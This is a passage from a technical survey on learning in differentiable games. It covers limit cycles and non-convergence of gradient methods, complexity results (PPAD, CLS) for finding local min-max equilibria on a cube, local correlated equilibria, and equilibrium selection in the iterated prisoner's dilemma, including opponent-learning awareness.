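so the origin repels as long as $\lambda$ is below $\tfrac12$. With a larger weight the method does converge, to the point where both players are worst off locally. Extragradient with a large step can fail in yet another way. If its trial step lands exactly on the origin, the gradient there is zero, and the players stay at a point that isn't critical.

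In continuous time, the players of this game circle the origin at a distance between 1 and 1.41. The quarter-turn symmetry holds here too, and the losses sum to zero, so each player's loss averages exactly zero over a lap. Unlike in the first game, cycling does not give the players a lower average loss than staying at the origin.

### Noisy learners and sets without critical points

Hsieh and colleagues reached a related conclusion at about the same time, for learners with noisy gradients and shrinking step sizes. In the long run, simultaneous and alternating gradient descent, extragradient and optimistic gradient all follow the same differential equation, $dw/dt=-\xi(w)$, because the differences between them vanish as the steps shrink. Methods that estimate gradients from loss values alone also follow it.

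Hsieh and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions on the noise and step sizes, such a run converges with probability one to an "internally chain-transitive" set, where one can travel from any point back to itself by following the equation and making arbitrarily small jumps. These sets contain only critical points when there is a single loss, but with several losses such a set may be a cycle that contains no critical point. Learners that start near an attracting cycle converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if their steps are small enough.

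They also proved that noisy learners avoid unstable critical points and unstable cycles with probability one. Avoiding unstable points may not help in a game, because the learners can leave one and get trapped in a cycle around it.

Letcher's result covers every reasonable algorithm, with or without noise and with fixed or shrinking steps, but it relies on games where a good resting point is missing or tiny. Hsieh and colleagues cover only a particular family of algorithms, but show that these can fail even when the game has an attracting critical point of ordinary size, as in the second of their examples above.

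Hsieh and colleagues also tried the Adam optimiser and its extragradient variant, with default settings, on their nearly bilinear game. Both came to rest at the origin, where player 2 is at a local maximum of its own loss. They take this to mean that Adam isn't reasonable in Letcher's sense. The origin falls just short of his definition because player 1's own curvature there is zero, but stopping there is hardly better than stopping at a point that meets it.

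### Methods that do converge

Two later methods escape some of these cycles, but the theorem determines what they must give up. *Escaping limit cycles* presents an extragradient method that sets its trial step length from the curvature at the current point. It reaches the attracting point in that second example, where a fixed trial step leads to the outer cycle. Its guarantee requires the weak Minty condition to hold with a small enough $\eta$. In Letcher's zero-sum game, the condition requires $\eta\ge\tfrac12$ near the origin, but the guarantee allows at most about 0.35 there, so it does not apply.

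*STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) went further, with a second-order method that provably converges for smooth zero-sum games on a box, given mild assumptions and a fixed starting corner. It converges to a point where no player can gain to first order, a condition that a strict maximum also meets. If each player in Letcher's zero-sum game must stay between $-2$ and 2, the origin is the only such point, because the gradients push inwards everywhere on the boundary. The method must therefore end at the origin, which is a strict maximum, so it converges only by giving up the second requirement of a reasonable algorithm.

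### Related barriers in games that have equilibria

Finite games always have a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, so Letcher's construction has no direct counterpart there. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, found a different obstacle in a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. They proved that no continuous, deterministic rule without memory can have exactly these equilibria as its long-run behaviour. Roughly, such a rule would squeeze the whole strategy space into a thin tube around the loop while keeping the loop fixed. The loop can shrink to a point within the whole space, so the rule would make it shrink to a point within the tube, which is impossible. A similar result for approximate equilibria holds for a set of games with positive volume.

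Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this depends heavily on the strict notion of convergence and on the unusual game. A rule that moves every profile straight towards one chosen equilibrium converges in every finite game, but using it requires computing the equilibrium first. They conjecture that if a convergent rule had steps that were easy to compute in every game, equilibria would also be easy to compute, which most complexity theorists doubt. Even the artificial rule of moving straight towards an equilibrium is unavailable in Letcher's games, because they have either no equilibrium or only one, which cannot be located from the gradients outside a tiny disc.

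In November 2026, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues extended the topological argument to a quadratic zero-sum game on a box in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*. In this game, the points where no player can gain to first order form a loop of six edges and one isolated point. No continuous deterministic rule can keep all these points fixed and also draw every starting point uniformly towards the set. The same holds for approximate versions of these points in an open set of nearby games.

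This result is less informative about learning than Letcher's theorem, because even a single learner with a single loss can fail the same test. One example is the double well $(x^2-1)^2$ on an interval containing its three critical points. A continuous rule maps an interval to an interval, so it cannot map this one into three separate neighbourhoods of the critical points while keeping each critical point fixed. Gradient descent with small steps still converges from every start, and it fails the test only because starts close to the hump at $x=0$ take arbitrarily long to leave. Soleymani and colleagues exclude randomised rules, discontinuous rules and methods that aim for one selected equilibrium from their result.

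### Whether such games arise in practice

Letcher concedes that his games may not be typical. He leaves open whether cycles arise in large games such as adversarial networks or multi-agent reinforcement learning. He mentions the hope that local equilibria in those games attract learners from large regions. Hsieh and colleagues likewise do not claim that spurious cycles are the main reason adversarial networks fail to train.

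The evidence so far comes mostly from small games. Policy gradient cycled in two linear-quadratic games despite starting near a global equilibrium, so learners can cycle even in games that have equilibria. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) cites experimental studies suggesting that chaos is common in game dynamics, even with few dimensions. However, the adversarial networks that Berard and colleagues measured rotated during training and still produced good images. These results don't establish how often a large trained system faces a game like Letcher's.

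If cycles are common, one response is to treat them as legitimate outcomes. Letcher is open to this, but warns that oscillating predictions could be dangerous in a self-driving car. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) applies this idea to finite games with any number of players. It identifies cycles in a game's preference graph, whose arrows show the moves that players would want to make, and shows that a cycle with no arrows leading out of it is stable under two standard learning processes. Knowing such a cycle at least makes it possible to predict which strategies the players will keep returning to, and in what order.

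## Min-max problems on a cube: how hard it is to find a local equilibrium

The failures described so far come from particular learning rules, or from games with no acceptable solution. A solution could also exist that no algorithm can find quickly, with or without gradients. Computer scientists have studied this question mostly for two-player zero-sum games on a cube, where player 1 chooses $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)$, player 2 chooses $y$ to maximise it, and every variable lies between 0 and 1. Most of the answers date from 2026.

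### How large a gain, over how large a move

An algorithm can only return approximate answers, so the target needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a radius $r$. An **$(\varepsilon, r)$-local equilibrium** is a profile at which no player can lower its loss by more than $\varepsilon$ by moving its strategy a distance of at most $r$. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) showed that the difficulty of finding one depends on how $\varepsilon$ compares with $r$.

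Suppose that no loss has a slope above 1. A move of length $r$ then changes a loss by at most $r$, so if $\varepsilon \ge r$, every profile is a solution. For smaller $\varepsilon$, let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the gradients. Away from the walls of the cube, the most player $i$ can gain is

$$r\,\|\nabla_i\ell_i\| + \tfrac12 Lr^2.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\tfrac12Lr^2$, it is enough to find a profile where every player's own gradient is small, which is a first-order condition. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, a player whose gradient is zero may still be able to move in a direction where its loss curves downward and reduce it by more than $\varepsilon$. If $r$ is as large as the cube, a local equilibrium is an approximate global equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether one exists, for an $\varepsilon$ that does not shrink as the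 game grows.

Their example of a game without a global equilibrium is $f=(x-y)^2$ on the unit square, where player 1 tries to match player 2 and player 2 tries to get away. On the diagonal $x=y$, both gradients are zero, and player 2 can gain $r^2$ by moving a distance $r$, if there is room. Every profile on the diagonal is therefore a solution when $\varepsilon\ge r^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is below about $0.17r^2$, there are no solutions, even in the corners, where the boundary limits player 2's moves.

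### Why a first-order solution always exists

On a cube, some profile always satisfies the first-order condition. Consider the map that takes each profile to the result of one projected gradient step:

$$T(x,y)=\big(\Pi[x-\nabla_xf(x,y)],\ \Pi[y+\nabla_yf(x,y)]\big),$$

where $\Pi$ returns any point outside the cube to the nearest point inside it. If $f$ has a continuous gradient, $T$ is a continuous map from the cube to itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map has a fixed point. At a fixed point, each variable either has zero derivative or sits at a wall with its owner's gradient step pushing it into the wall, so neither player can gain to first order.

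This does not contradict the examples of games without local equilibria, because at a fixed point of $T$ a player may still be able to do better by moving a short distance. On the diagonal of $(x-y)^2$, player 2 is at the minimum of the function it is maximising. The strict maximum in Letcher's zero-sum game is another such point. A fixed point may also exist only because the cube has a boundary, where a player stops even though its loss would keep falling beyond it.

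The first-order condition is therefore weak, and Bernasconi and colleagues point out that this makes hardness results stronger. The standard kinds of local solution, including local min-max points, all satisfy the condition, so an algorithm that can't quickly find a point satisfying it can't quickly find any of those solutions either.

### Three kinds of search

NP-hardness, the usual evidence that a problem is difficult, is poorly suited to problems that always have a solution. Theorists instead use complexity classes, each based on a different reason why a solution must exist. Each class has a model problem on a graph with $2^n$ nodes. The graph is too large to write down, but a small program computes the neighbours of any node.

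- **PLS** (polynomial local search), the class behind the saddle problem that was hard at sixty digits, consists of downhill searches. Each node has a score, and the task is to find a node from which the program offers no improvement. One must exist because scores cannot improve forever.
- **PPAD** is the class of path-following searches. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other end of a path. One must exist because every path has two ends. No score tells the searcher how far along it is.
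- **CLS** (continuous local search) combines the two: the searcher follows a path along which a score steadily improves. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the complete problems in any of the three classes. With $n=100$, a path may have about $10^{30}$ nodes.

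Finding a Brouwer fixed point and finding a mixed Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game that need not be zero-sum are both PPAD-complete. Finding a first-order solution for a *single* loss on a cube is CLS-complete. Gradient descent is a path-following search in which the loss measures progress.

Kontogiannis and colleagues sorted the accuracy regimes into these classes for games in which two players share one loss and each controls one number between 0 and 1. Such games always have a local equilibrium, at the lowest point of the shared loss. In the table, $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants.

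| Accuracy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon\ge r$ | Trivial, since every profile is a solution |
| $r^2\le\varepsilon<r$ | CLS-complete |
| $\varepsilon=cr^{2+\gamma}$ with $\gamma\le1$ | PLS-hard |
| $\varepsilon=cr^{2+\gamma}$ with $\gamma>1$ | As hard as any search that is fast with free answers to NP questions |

The boundaries follow from Taylor's theorem. The gradient predicts the loss with an error of order $r^2$, and adding second derivatives reduces the error to order $r^3$. First and second derivatives at the current point therefore cannot rule out a gain below $r^3$.

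### Why opposed objectives make the search harder

The CLS-hardness of minimisation, like the hardness of the saddle problem, matters only when we require accuracy to very many digits. Suppose a shared loss takes values between 0 and 1, and its slope along some downhill path is always at least $\varepsilon$. The loss drops by at least $\varepsilon$ per unit of length, so the path can't be longer than $1/\varepsilon$. An exponentially long downhill path must therefore have an exponentially small slope somewhere.

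With opposed objectives this limit disappears. Daskalakis and colleagues compare paths along which at least one player improves at each point. $f$ falls when player 1 moves and rises when player 2 moves, so a path that keeps turning can be exponentially long while $f$ stays between 0 and 1 and the slope stays large. It can also close into a loop, as in the game $xy$. The value of $f$ at a point doesn't show how far along the path the point is, so a searcher can't skip ahead by looking for lower values.

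### From linked constraints to independent ones

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a first-order solution is PPAD-complete, even when $1/\varepsilon$ is only polynomial in the number of variables. But their proof needed linked constraints, where one player's allowed strategies depend on the other's choice, as when two players share a budget. The players' constraints in an adversarial network are not linked in this way.

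Later simplifications of the proof make clear what the link was for. Take any vector field $F$ on the cube and let

$$f(x,y)=F(x)\cdot(y-x).$$

Player 2's gradient step goes in the direction $F(x)$, and Player 1's goes in the direction $F(x)-J_F(x)^{\mathsf T}(y-x)$, where $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. If the constraints force $x$ and $y$ to stay close together, the second term is negligible and both players move along $F$. They can stop only where $F$ is zero or points into a wall, and for a general $F$, finding such a point is as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when constraints link $x$ and $y$, the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear $f$. The hardness comes from these constraints, since bilinear problems without them are convex-concave and easy.

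Without the link, something else has to keep $x$ close to $y$. In games that aren't zero-sum, we can reward one player for copying the other. In a zero-sum game, that reward is also a penalty for the player being copied, who then has a reason to move away.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves a partial hardness result using games in which the players' roles are interchangeable, so that $f(x,y)=-f(y,x)$. Finding a first-order solution with $x=y$ in such a game is PPAD-complete, even if $f$ is quadratic. Two learners that start at the same point and follow the same rule always have $x=y$, so they can only reach solutions of this kind. They therefore cannot always converge in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This covers simultaneous gradient descent,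 extragradient and most of the other rules in the earlier sections, but it leaves open whether an algorithm that treats the players differently could find a solution in polynomial time.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (February 2026) that the problem is PPAD-hard on the cube with independent constraints. Their proof stores information in the distance between $x$ and $y$ instead of forcing them to be equal.

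The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit of logic gates with feedback loops. The task is to assign the values 0, 1 or "undefined" to the nodes so that every gate works correctly. In the game, each node $q$ has its own block of variables for each player. The node has the value 1 if the players are far apart in that block, and 0 if they are close together. The objective is roughly

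$$f=\sum_q s_q\,H_q+\sum_q\sum_i M_i\,(x^q_i-y^q_i)^2.$$

Here $s_q$ is the value that node $q$ should have, computed from the inputs of its gate. $H_q$ is a small game in the variables of node $q$ that should drive the players apart when $s_q=1$.

The trouble is feedback. The variables of node $q$ also affect every gate that takes $q$ as an input, and this adds an unwanted term to both players' gradients. The proof deals with it by giving each node $n$ copies of its variables, each with a different constant $M_i$, spaced evenly from a negative to a positive value. Apart from the contribution of $H_q$, both players then feel the same push on copy $i$,

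$$-2\,(M_i+\Delta_q)(x^q_i-y^q_i),$$

where $\Delta_q$ measures the feedback. If $M_i+\Delta_q$ is large, the push sends both players towards the same wall, unless they are already within a distance of order $1/|M_i+\Delta_q|$. Over all copies these distances form a harmonic series, so they sum to only about $\log n$. The feedback depends on that sum, so it also grows no faster than $\log n$, while the constants $M_i$ cover a much wider range. For some copies $M_i$ therefore nearly cancels $\Delta_q$, and on those copies $H_q$ controls what the players do.

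The construction needs $H_q$ to be zero whenever the players choose the same point, and Brouwer's theorem implies that any such game has an equilibrium where they do. That equilibrium could give the node the wrong value. Bernasconi and Castiglioni allow such equilibria but make them hard to find. They build $H_q$ from a linear vector field, much as in the linked construction, so that any equilibrium where the players choose the same point solves a second PPAD-hard problem. Every solution of the whole game therefore either gives the circuit's nodes the correct values or solves the second problem.

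Unless PPAD equals CLS, these games therefore have no general, easily computed measure of progress that works as the loss does for a single learner. If some easily computed, continuous rule always improved such a measure until it reached a solution, the problem would belong to CLS, and the two classes would be the same. Biggar and colleagues similarly concluded that, unless PPAD equals CLS, no learning rule with easily computed steps can converge to Nash equilibria in every finite game while an easily computed quantity falls along the way.

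### Counting queries

PPAD-hardness is conditional, because a fast algorithm for PPAD might exist. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved an unconditional lower bound for algorithms that access $f$ only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points, as gradient methods do. Any such algorithm needs at least $2^{d^c}$ queries, up to constants, for some $c>0$, where $d$ is the number of variables. This holds even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks only as a power of $1/d$ and the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries.

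The February proof could not give this bound, because in Pure-Circuit the algorithm is given the whole circuit and has nothing to query. Bernasconi and colleagues added a new kind of gate, whose behaviour the algorithm can learn only through queries. They also replaced the hidden linear problem with one based on Brouwer's theorem, for which exponential query bounds have been known since 1989.

A single learner's bound of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries does not grow with $d$. With two opposing players, algorithms still find a suitable local solution with polynomially many queries if $f$ is concave in $y$ but not convex in $x$. The exponential number of queries arises when neither player's problem is convex.

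When there are few variables, exhaustive search gives an upper bound on the number of queries needed. Brouwer's theorem guarantees an exact first-order solution, and because the gradients are Lipschitz, a grid with spacing proportional to $\varepsilon$ contains an approximate solution near it. With one variable per player, searching the grid takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries. For a single loss in one variable, bisection takes a number of steps proportional to the number of digits of accuracy, and one might hope for a similar method here.

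Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues ruled this out in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026). With one variable per player, the problem is CLS-hard, and any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries. They adapted a construction for minimisation, replacing its downhill valleys with paths that suit one player descending and the other ascending. They also had to check separately that the walls created no false solutions. Up to a constant, the bound is about 30 queries at three digits of accuracy and $10^{30}$ at sixty digits.

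So games with two variables, like minimisation, are hard only at very high accuracy. Games with many variables are hard even at much lower accuracy, but minimisation with many variables is not.

### Quadratic objectives and teams

The first hardness proofs used functions that encode entire circuits. In June 2026 two groups independently showed that the problem is hard even for simpler, quadratic functions. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness even when $f$ contains no squared variables and each variable appears in at most three terms.

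This seems surprising, because the gradient of a quadratic is linear, and without the cube's constraints one could find a critical point by solving linear equations. On the cube, each variable may be at 0, at 1 or in between. Once we know which case holds for each variable, we again only have to solve linear equations, but with $d$ variables per player there are $3^{2d}$ combinations. The exponential query bound can't apply here, since $2d+1$ gradient evaluations determine a quadratic up to a constant. But even when the quadratic is fully known, there is no fast algorithm for finding a local equilibrium unless PPAD problems are easy.

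The other group, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, obtained the quadratic result in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) while studying finite games between two teams. Teammates share a loss but randomise independently. The probability that two teammates make a particular pair of moves is the product of their separate probabilities, so the expected loss is not convex in the team's joint strategy.

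Linear programming quickly solves the classical zero-sum game, which has one player on each side. With two players against one, finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete, as the same group had shown in 2025, but the problem is hard only at exponentially fine accuracy. With two against two, it is PPAD-complete at accuracy that is only polynomially fine in the size of the game, which makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium in a game with arbitrary losses.

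### What this means for trained networks

These results show that no method can find a first-order solution of *every* smooth zero-sum game on a cube in a number of gradient steps polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. A convergence theorem for such games must therefore assume more than smoothness, guarantee something weaker, or allow more than polynomially many steps. The methods in the earlier sections fit this pattern. If PPAD problems are hard, the hard games must violate Dong, Yao and Zhang's regularity condition, and STay-ON-the-Ridge comes with no useful bound on the number of steps.

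Bernasconi and Castiglioni go further and offer hardness as the fundamental reason why adversarial networks are frustrating to train. The evidence for this is weak. Gradient learners fail even on $xy$, one of the easiest games to solve, so a failure to converge does not indicate a hard problem. Nobody has shown that games between real networks resemble the hard constructions, in which the players' positions simulate a circuit with feedback. Training a network to a *global* minimum is also hard in the worst case, yet practitioners usually get good results.

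The hardness theorems also assume an accuracy $\varepsilon$ that shrinks as a power of the number of variables, $d$. For a network with a billion weights, even $1/d$ is $10^{-9}$, which is finer than noisy training achieves. Anagnostides and colleagues list the case of fixed accuracy as an open question for team games with a constant number of players.

The theorems imply that a new optimiser can do for zero-sum games what gradient descent does for single losses only if it exploits some property of the games that people actually train on. Before 2026, it was possible that a better update rule would be enough. Nobody has identified such a property for neural networks.

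### An easier target: local correlated equilibria

Another response is to change what counts as a solution. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single profile with a probability distribution over profiles. The idea comes from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a profile at random and tells each player its own strategy. Fix a set $\Phi$ of deviation rules, each of which turns a player's strategy into another one. The distribution is an $\varepsilon$-approximate $\Phi$-equilibrium if no player can apply one of these rules to every strategy it receives and lower its average loss by more than $\varepsilon$.

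If each rule moves a strategy by at most $r$, the result is a **local correlated equilibrium**. The simplest rules add the same vector $v$ to every strategy and, if the sum is outside the allowed set, replace it with the nearest point in the set.

Gradient descent reaches this target almost automatically. Suppose that player $i$ never touches a wall. Adding up its updates over $T$ steps and dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

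$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_i\ell_i(w_t)=\frac{w_{i,1}-w_{i,T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The left-hand side is the player's average gradient over the run. If its strategy stays in a region of diameter $D$, the average gradient has length at most $D/(\gamma T)$, even if the gradient is never small at any single step. Now draw one of the $T$ profiles at random. A fixed shift of length at most $r$ gains the player, on average, no more than

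$$\frac{rD}{\gamma T}+\tfrac12Lr^2.$$

The first term vanishes with time, and the second is the usual limit of first-order information. The argument doesn't require convexity or convergence, and it holds whatever the other players do. Boundaries complicate it, but Cai and colleagues proved that when all players use projected gradient descent, the profiles they play form an $(\varepsilon+\tfrac12Lr^2)$-approximate equilibrium of this kind after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Optimistic gradient needs about $1/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ steps.

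The attracting orbit of the Van der Pol game illustrates the change of target. In continuous time, player 1's average gradient over a lap is zero, and a fixed shift $v$ changes its average loss by

$$\tfrac12v^2\big(\overline{x^2}-1\big)+\tfrac1{12}v^4,$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average of $x^2$ over the lap. This average is well above 1, so every shift makes player 1 worse off. Player 2's average loss doesn't change under any shift. The cycle that counted as a failure to converge is therefore an exact equilibrium against fixed shifts of any size.

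Ahunbay (2024), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, extended the argument to shifts that vary with the strategy profile. If the players deviate along the gradient of any smooth function $h$ of the profile, then to first order their total gain per unit of deviation is the average rate at which $h$ changes along the learners' path. Over a run of length $\tau$ this is $(h(\text{end})-h(\text{start}))/\tau$, which goes to zero as $\tau$ grows if $h$ is bounded. For strategy sets such as cubes and spheres, step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$ make the error fall roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. Only the players whose strategies affect $h$ need to use equal step sizes.

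This makes the concept informative in some games. Suppose some $h$ decreases along the learners' path everywhere except at the equilibria. Then its average rate of change can go to zero only if the distribution concentrates on those equilibria. One can similarly bound the average of another quantity, such as total loss, by finding a suitable $h$.

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, treat the same idea as a relaxation of the first-order condition itself. They look for a distribution of profiles $w$ such that

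$$\mathbb E\big[\xi(w)\cdot(\phi(w)-w)\big]\ge-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every rule }\phi\text{ in }\Phi.$$

If $\Phi$ contains all linear maps from the strategy set to itself, an algorithm finds such a distribution in time polynomial in $d$ and in the number of *digits* of accuracy, although it is slow in practice. If $\Phi$ contains all maps, or even just the quadratic ones, the problem is PPAD-hard again. In some games, solutions to the relaxed problem still yield an ordinary equilibrium. For $xy$ on a square around the origin, $\xi(w)\cdot(w'-w)$ is linear in $w$, so the mean of any exact solution is an ordinary equilibrium, which is another way to see why averaging works there.

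### What the easier target gives up

The guarantee covers only players who ignore the time. Suppose the learners in the game $xy$ circle the origin at radius 1. A player who sees only its own strategy can't gain by deviating, because the other player's strategy is equally likely to be positive or negative. But if player 1 knows where they are on the circle, it can shift by 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of $y$, which lowers its average loss by about 0.064. An opponent that watches the learners and predicts their next positions can therefore exploit them, even though the distribution of their play is an equilibrium.

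The distribution is also joint across the players, so using it requires picking one random moment from training and loading every player's parameters from that moment. If each player draws its own moment, the correlation is lost and the guarantee no longer holds. A designer who owns all the networks can arrange a joint draw, but competitors would need a mediator.

Stability also depends on what happens when a deviating player reaches the boundary. Suppose the player moves in a fixed direction and stops when it hits a wall, instead of sliding along it to the nearest allowed point. Cai and colleagues constructed a sequence of linear losses on which gradient descent never becomes stable against such moves, because the average gain from deviating stays proportional to $r$ no matter how long it runs.

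Cai and colleagues proved that if $\Phi$ contains all local rules, reaching an accuracy of order $r^{2+c}$ instead of $r^2$ is NP-hard for any fixed $c>0$, even with a single player. Correlation removes the difficulty of having several players, but it doesn't help a player find a direction of downward curvature among many variables.

Large deviations are manageable if the list of them is short. For any finite $\Phi$, Cai and colleagues give a randomised method that protects every player against all the rules in $\Phi$, however far they move a strategy. Each player keeps a weight on every rule and raises the weights of rules that would have helped. To choose a strategy, the player starts from a fixed one, applies a long chain of rules drawn according to the weights, and picks a random point along the chain. Applying one more random rule barely changes the distribution of that point, so on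 average the player would gain almost nothing by applying it.

With two players, 1,000 rules each and losses between 0 and 1, the bound gives an accuracy of 0.1 with 99% probability after about 78,000 rounds. As the number of rules grows, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, but the work per round grows linearly. Covering *all* large deviations in $d$ dimensions this way would take a list of rules whose length is exponential in $d$, so in practice a player is protected only against the large deviations on the list.

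## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: which equilibrium the learners reach

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, gradient learners usually approach a global Nash equilibrium. But the game has infinitely many equilibria, and the learners tend to end up at the worst one.

### Two equilibria of the same game

In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used returns of −1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector against −3 for its partner. As losses, with player 1's first:

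| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating raises a player's own loss by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. If the players meet only once, both should defect. Here they repeat the round forever, and a loss $t$ rounds ahead counts $\delta^t$ times as much as one now, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. Multiplying the discounted total by $1-\delta$ turns it into an average loss per round.

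A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. "Always defect" sets all five to 0. "Tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Suppose that player 2 reacts only to player 1's last move, cooperating with probability $q_C$ after cooperation and $q_D$ after defection. Call the gap $r=q_C-q_D$ player 2's responsiveness. A cooperative move costs player 1 a loss of 1 now and saves it $2r$ in the next round, so it changes player 1's discounted loss by

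$$1-2\delta r.$$

The effects of separate moves add up, so this number determines player 1's best reply. Against always defect, $r=0$ and every cooperative move adds 1 to player 1's loss, so the best reply is to defect in every round. Against tit-for-tat, $r=1$. Each defection then reduces the current loss by 1 but adds $2\delta$ in discounted future loss, a net gain of $1-2\delta$, which is zero or negative if $\delta\ge\tfrac12$. Defecting forever gives losses of 0, 2, 2, 2 and so on, a discounted average of $2\delta$ instead of the 1 from cooperating throughout. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gives 0, 3, 1, 1 and so on, which is also no better than cooperating throughout when $\delta\ge\tfrac12$.

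Two players who always defect are therefore at a global equilibrium where each loses 2 a round, and two tit-for-tat players are at another where each loses 1. In both cases, neither player could do better by switching to any other policy, even one with a longer memory, so the problem is which global equilibrium the learners reach, not whether they stop at one that is only local. No equilibrium can be worse for either player than mutual defection, because a player who always defects never loses more than 2 a round.

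### Why independent learners defect

Player 1's gradient favours cooperation only if player 2's responsiveness $r$ exceeds $1/(2\delta)$. Foerster and colleagues used $\delta=0.96$, which puts the threshold at about 0.52. A player whose five probabilities all start near one half has a responsiveness near zero, so the other player learns to defect. If both players start this way, both cooperate less and less, and neither becomes responsive enough for the other's gradient to favour cooperation.

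A common way to initialize the players is to draw each parameter from a standard normal distribution and pass it through a sigmoid to get a probability. If we draw $q_C$ and $q_D$ this way, $r$ exceeds 0.52 only about 4% of the time. Even then cooperation may not last, because the responsive player may be learning to defect against an unresponsive partner.

The drift comes from local search, since a player choosing between whole policies would often choose differently. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) measures how attractive defection is by the highest probability of a cooperative partner at which always defecting is still optimal. If both players choose between always defect and tit-for-tat, this probability is $(1-\delta)/\delta$ for the losses above, or 1 in 24 at $\delta=0.96$. A player who thinks the partner is more likely than that to play tit-for-tat should play it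 too. A gradient learner does not compare the two policies, because its gradient measures only the effect of small changes to its current policy.

Once the learners defect, small gradients keep them defecting. The slope of the sigmoid at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at one half but only about 0.01 at $p=0.01$. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite parameter, so learners can approach always defect or tit-for-tat but never reach them, just as gradient descent on $e^{-x}$ keeps increasing $x$ without reaching a minimum. The loss is also flat in probabilities that apply only after rare outcomes. If each player cooperates in 5% of rounds independently, mutual cooperation happens in one round in 400, so the probability of cooperating after it barely affects the loss. At either exact equilibrium, three of the five probabilities have no effect at all because the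 outcomes they respond to never occur, so neither equilibrium is strict.

Some starting strategies lead to cooperation. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of their runs. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) shows that slight differences between starting strategies can change the outcome, especially near the edge of the region that leads to defection. It also shows that some starting strategies end with one player exploiting the other.

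The learning rule matters as well. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that, in a simplified process where players adjust towards best replies, between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting configurations lead to a particular cooperative equilibrium for a suitable range of discount factors. Q-learners, which store an estimate of the long-run value of each move, can even escape from always defect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that if the initial estimates are optimistic enough and the learning rate is small, the learners end up playing Pavlov, a policy that cooperates after the two players made the same move and defects otherwise. With the losses above, Pavlov is not quite an equilibrium, because a single defection against it reduces the defector's loss by 1 now and increases it by only $\delta$ in the next round.

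### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster and colleagues changed what each player minimises. In learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), player 1 considers its loss *after* player 2 has taken a gradient step of size $\eta$:

$$\ell_1\big(w_1,\;w_2-\eta\nabla_2\ell_2\big)\approx\ell_1-\eta\,(\nabla_2\ell_1)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_2\ell_2.$$

Player 2's step depends on $w_1$, because player 2's gradient does. Differentiating through that dependence adds one term to the ordinary update:

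$$w_1\leftarrow w_1-\gamma\nabla_1\ell_1+\gamma\eta\,\big(\nabla^2_{21}\ell_2\big)^{\mathsf T}\nabla_2\ell_1.$$

Player 1 uses the matrix $\nabla^2_{21}\ell_2$, the lower-left block of the game Jacobian, to steer player 2's learning in a direction that lowers player 1's loss.

A stripped-down version of the dilemma makes it clear why this produces reciprocity. Let player 2 cooperate with probability $y$, let player 1 cooperate with probability $a+ry$, and ignore discounting. The average losses are

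$$\ell_1=2+a+ry-2y,\qquad \ell_2=2+y-2(a+ry).$$

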